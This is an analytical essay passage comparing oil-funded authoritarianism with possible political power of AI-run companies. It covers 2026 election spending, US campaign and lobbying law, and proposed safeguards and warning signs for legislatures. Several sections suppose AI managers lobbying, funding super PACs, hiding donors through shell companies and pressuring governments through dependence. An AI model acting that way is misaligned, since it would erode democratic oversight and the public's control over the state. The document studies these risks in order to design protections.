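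Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule, even outside the Middle East. Other minerals had a similar effect, but non-mineral commodities did not. Ross found at least limited support for three explanations: governments with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favors, they can pay for stronger security forces, and oil-based growth may not bring the social changes that usually lead to democracy.

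Comparing countries is difficult because they differ in many ways besides oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, was already an absolute monarchy when prospectors found oil there in 1938. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore followed each country over time, using data going back as far as 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources. Many of their calculations even suggested that resources helped democracy.

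Andersen and Ross reanalyzed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and concluded that both sides were partly right. Oil made little difference until the 1970s, but since about 1980 it has strongly hindered moves to democracy. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries that produced at least $100 worth per person. The rate was five times as high when the threshold was $500.

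Andersen and Ross think the change came from a shift in who received the oil profits. Before the 1970s, a few Western oil companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalized the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms, and the profit went to the state. Most of the long dataset also covers years when few countries had much oil income. As late as 1949, only four produced $100 worth of oil per person, compared with 49 in 2006.

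Smith and Waldner are not convinced of a general resource curse. They find almost all the harm in the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, while Latin America's oil producers became democratic. They suggest that oil may even have helped some new democracies survive.

Oil money has helped some authoritarian governments stay in power. This fairly narrow claim holds up best in the dispute, and Ross (2013), in a review of the research titled *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, similarly concluded that oil makes authoritarian regimes more durable. This does not show that oil turns established democracies into dictatorships. Norway was a stable democracy with an effective civil service before it found oil, and it still is one.

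Fear of revolt can also lead rulers to treat their people well. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and were each ruled by one autocrat for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births to 9, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that such generosity may not last, and that AI could help a state spot a revolt before it became a threat.

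### How far AI revenue resembles oil

A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected on the forum LessWrong that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways to prove anything about institutions. AI-run companies also differ from oil wells, and the differences do not all point the same way:

| | Oil | AI-run companies | People's position compared with an oil state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for human workers | Few in the oil fields, many in government and the army | Possibly few anywhere | Worse |
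| Political activity | The people who control the oil do the lobbying | AI managers could lobby and advise officials themselves | Worse |
| Ability to leave | Oil fields can't move | Profit and computing can | Worse |
| How long the money lasts | Wells run dry and prices crash | AI may keep improving | Worse, since the state has less reason to develop other industries |
| Customers | Mostly abroad | Partly households at home | Better, while companies need those households' money |
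| Government at the start | Often authoritarian | Democratic in many countries | Better |

The most important difference is probably that oil states still need workers. Even a very rich oil state needs people to guard its palaces and run its ministries, and those people can refuse. Oil states are therefore better evidence of what happens when a government stops needing its citizens' taxes than of what happens when it stops needing their work.

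If oil became harmful to democracy only when governments captured the profit, as Andersen and Ross found, a heavy tax on AI-run companies could create the same problem. A light tax would avoid this but leave the money with the companies. The state could avoid both problems by passing much of the proceeds to citizens as shares and keeping broad taxes that most people still pay.

According to Drago and Laine, taxes on companies provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75%. If company taxes grew fivefold while all other taxes fell by half, the average OECD country would get about 57% of its revenue from companies. That country would then depend more on companies than Norway does on oil, though the money would come from many companies, not all of them AI-run.

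### What political money bought in 2026

The US midterm elections of November 2026 showed that a rich industry can lose. Much of the AI industry's money went through super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists the main donors to Leading the Future, the largest network on the industry's side. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million.

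Hashim (2026) reported in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the network lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race it had entered, while groups that favored AI safety rules did very well. Hashim expected members of Congress to fear the industry less as a result. Local voters opposed the industry even more strongly. By Gage's count, 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers went against it.

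*Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts the cryptocurrency and AI industries together. By the morning after the election, their side had lost nine of the 12 competitive races that had been decided. Their super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those 12 races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of the $250 million total probably came from cryptocurrency groups, so it is a poor measure of the AI industry's efforts.

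The defeat is weaker evidence than it first appears that voters can resist money, because the AI industry's side was outspent. Gage puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $27.9 million for the industry and $44.4 million for safety and populist groups. Some of the safety side's money also came from an AI company, Anthropic, which gave $20 million to Public First Action, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*.

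It is also unclear how much AI mattered to voters. Hashim thinks it decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures, but Gage cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. Both could be right, since many people who cared about AI might have voted for the same party anyway.

Money may matter more in primaries, where fewer people vote and party labels don't help them choose. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the two main AI networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York legislature, lost the primary. One race can't show that the money caused the defeat, and Bores said the spending helped draw attention to AI. But Leading the Future still had $34 million in late October,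 and legislators may avoid opposing a group that has that much left to spend.

Companies also lobby between elections. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta spent $5.8 million on lobbying, and Nvidia's spending rose to $1.9 million from $80,000 a year earlier, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. Public support can also be cheap to collect. Transformer reported that a group called Build American AI advertised a list of more than 500,000 supporters after spending at least half a million dollars on ads to gather them, or about a dollar a name.

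These sums are small compared with what a tax could cost. If AI-run companies together earned $100 billion a year, a 10-point tax increase would cost them $10 billion annually. Spending $250 million against it would pay for itself within a year if it raised the chance of defeating the tax by 2.5 percentage points. Human executives may hold back because they dislike a cause or worry about their reputations, but an AI manager instructed to maximize profit might treat the campaign simply as a good investment.

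### What American law would let an AI-run company spend

American companies may not give money directly to candidates for federal office. But in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled that the government can't limit what companies spend on elections independently of candidates. Most companies can also give unlimited amounts to super PACs, though federal contractors face tighter limits on contributions. None of these rules depends on whether a person or an AI system manages the company, so an AI-run company with $50 million in the bank could apparently give all of it to a super PAC.

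A court might still treat such a company differently. One reason the Supreme Court gave for protecting companies' political speech is that they are associations of citizens. That reason is weak when the owners never hear about the spending, and it doesn't apply to a company with no owners. But the Court also reasoned that voters benefit from hearing more speech, whoever the speaker is. That reasoning would protect an AI-run company's advertisements as much as anyone else's.

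The closest existing restriction is a federal rule that bars foreign citizens who are not permanent residents from taking part in an American company's decisions about election spending. In 2011 a federal court upheld the underlying ban on foreign spending in elections, reasoning that a country may exclude foreigners from its self-government, and the Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 2012. An AI system is not a foreign national under these rules, but Congress could write a similar rule that let it manage everything in a company except political spending.

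Another gap is in federal lobbying law, which requires companies to register their lobbyists but defines a lobbyist as an individual. An AI agent that wrote to every member of Congress about a tax bill would probably not count as a lobbyist, so a company that lobbied only through AI agents might not have to register or report what it spent.

Disclosure rules also work badly when money passes through several companies. Bot Mutiny's summary says that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleged this broke disclosure rules. An AI manager could create such companies far more cheaply, and a search for the original donor might lead only to another AI-run company.

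### When officials can't do without a company

A government can also lose control by outsourcing services. Suppose an AI-run company pays welfare benefits to 20 million people, and the ministry has dismissed the staff who used to do it. A minister who wants to raise the company's taxes then has to consider what would happen if it gave up the contract, even if it has made no threat to do so.

Governments still act against important AI suppliers. In March 2026, the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, Transformer reported, and Anthropic sued. Such a decision is easier when other developers are selling powerful models, as they were at the time, because a government with only one possible supplier has much more to lose.

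Relying on a company's taxes can also influence a government. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple. Ireland, which relied on a small number of foreign companies for much of its corporate tax, fought the order alongside Apple for eight years and lost in 2024. Many Irish voters had good reason to want to keep these employers, and Ireland remained a healthy democracy. The case shows a company's interests shaping one policy, which is well short of losing control of the state.

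Threats to leave will carry more weight if other countries compete for AI-run companies, as Argentina hopes to do.

### Safeguards to enact early

Arbel and colleagues write that the opportunity to build legal infrastructure for AI agents exists now but will not last indefinitely. The same applies to political safeguards, because AI-run companies don't yet have much money to spend on opposing them. LawAI, a research group, proposes "radical optionality", a strategy in which governments would avoid overregulation for now but quickly build the institutions, sources of information and legal powers they might need later.

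A ban on political spending by AI-run companies would be the most direct safeguard. It would have to cover gifts to super PACs and trade associations, and lobbying by AI agents. Owners could still spend their own dividends on politics, but a person would have to make the decision. The main objection in the United States is that the courts might strike the ban down. A state could try to withhold the power to spend on politics when it creates a new type of company, as campaigners in Montana proposed in 2025 for companies in general. But in *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a company must give up free speech in return for its legal privileges. A ban also would not have covered the three largest gifts to Leading the Future on Gage's list, because they came from people.

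Governments could also limit how much they depend on any one company. The cap on any one AI model's share of a sector could extend to companies that run public services. Refusing a company's taxes makes little sense, but governments could save some of the money. If one company pays 8% of a country's taxes, saving two years' worth of its payments would give the government two years to raise the money elsewhere after losing the company. However, several suppliers usually cost more than one, the best supplier may also be the safest, and politicians will want to spend the reserve on something more popular.

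Tax rates could rise automatically as the companies' share of assets grew. In the earlier example of AI-run companies that reinvest everything, suppose the tax on their profit starts at 21% and rises by 3.2 percentage points for each 1% of all assets they hold. When they hold 20%, the rate is

21% + (20 × 3.2%) = 85%

At that rate the companies' share would stop growing, so it would never exceed 20%. It would take about 26 years to reach 10%. Because the tax increase would already be in the law, companies that had become powerful would have to persuade the legislature to stop it, and legislators would not need the courage to pass a new one.

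AI-run companies might persuade lawmakers to postpone or repeal a tax that rises automatically with the companies' share of the economy. In 1997 Congress adopted a formula that would automatically cut Medicare's payments to doctors if spending grew too fast. It let one cut take effect in 2002, but postponed later cuts 17 times and repealed the formula in 2015. Doctors were well organized, and the cost of each postponement fell on taxpayers who hardly noticed. An automatic tax also requires an accurate measure of the companies' share, which companies could hide by appointing humans as managers in name only. And it gives individual companies little reason to behave better, since the rate each pays depends on the growth of all of them.

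The state also needs the power to suspend a company and practice in using that power. A threat to close a company is credible only if someone else can do its work the next day. American regulators often close a failing bank on a Friday, and its branches reopen under a new owner on Monday. A regulator could practice a similar handover at an AI-run company by suspending the AI manager's access for one weekend a year and having a backup team run the service.

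Drills would cost money and could cause failures. Hackers might steal the power to suspend a company, and a government could use it to punish a company for criticizing a minister or refusing a contract. A fair law would state the grounds for suspension and limit it to, say, 14 days unless a judge extended it. But a company that provided a vital service could do a lot of damage while the regulator sought a court order, so the regulator would need to be able to act first and defend its decision afterwards.

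A future legislature could repeal any of these laws. Putting them in a constitution would make repeal harder, but it would also make a badly chosen threshold harder to correct. Drago and Laine's own remedies include spreading AI that helps people work instead of replacing them, and bringing democratic institutions closer to ordinary people. These would take longer than passing a law, but they would give people some power that would remain even if a particular law were repealed.

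### Warning signs for a legislature

A legislature could track most of the political risks with records that governments already hold or could easily collect:

| What to track | Worrying change | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Share of public revenue from the largest AI-run company | It exceeds what the government's reserves could replace | Tax office |
| Political spending by AI-run companies and their owners | More of it passes through newly created companies | Election regulator and company register |
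| Vital services that only one company or AI model can run | The number rises, or suspension drills fail | Regulators |
| Laws that AI systems draft | Legislators can't explain what they voted for | Interviews about a random sample of clauses |
| Tax cuts and exemptions after a company threatens to leave | They become more frequent | Published records of ministers' meetings |
| Soldiers, police and tax inspectors who are human | AI replaces them faster than it replaces other public employees | Government payroll |

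Some of these figures would be ambiguous on their own. The share of government revenue that comes from AI-run companies would rise if the companies were gaining power over the government, but also if the government had successfully taxed them. Their political spending could fall because a ban was working, or because they no longer needed to spend anything to get their way.

A more direct sign is whether the legislature still passes laws that AI-run companies oppose, and whether officials enforce them against the largest companies. If several years go by without such a law, legislators should find out whether the bills failed on their merits or because members were afraid to vote for them.
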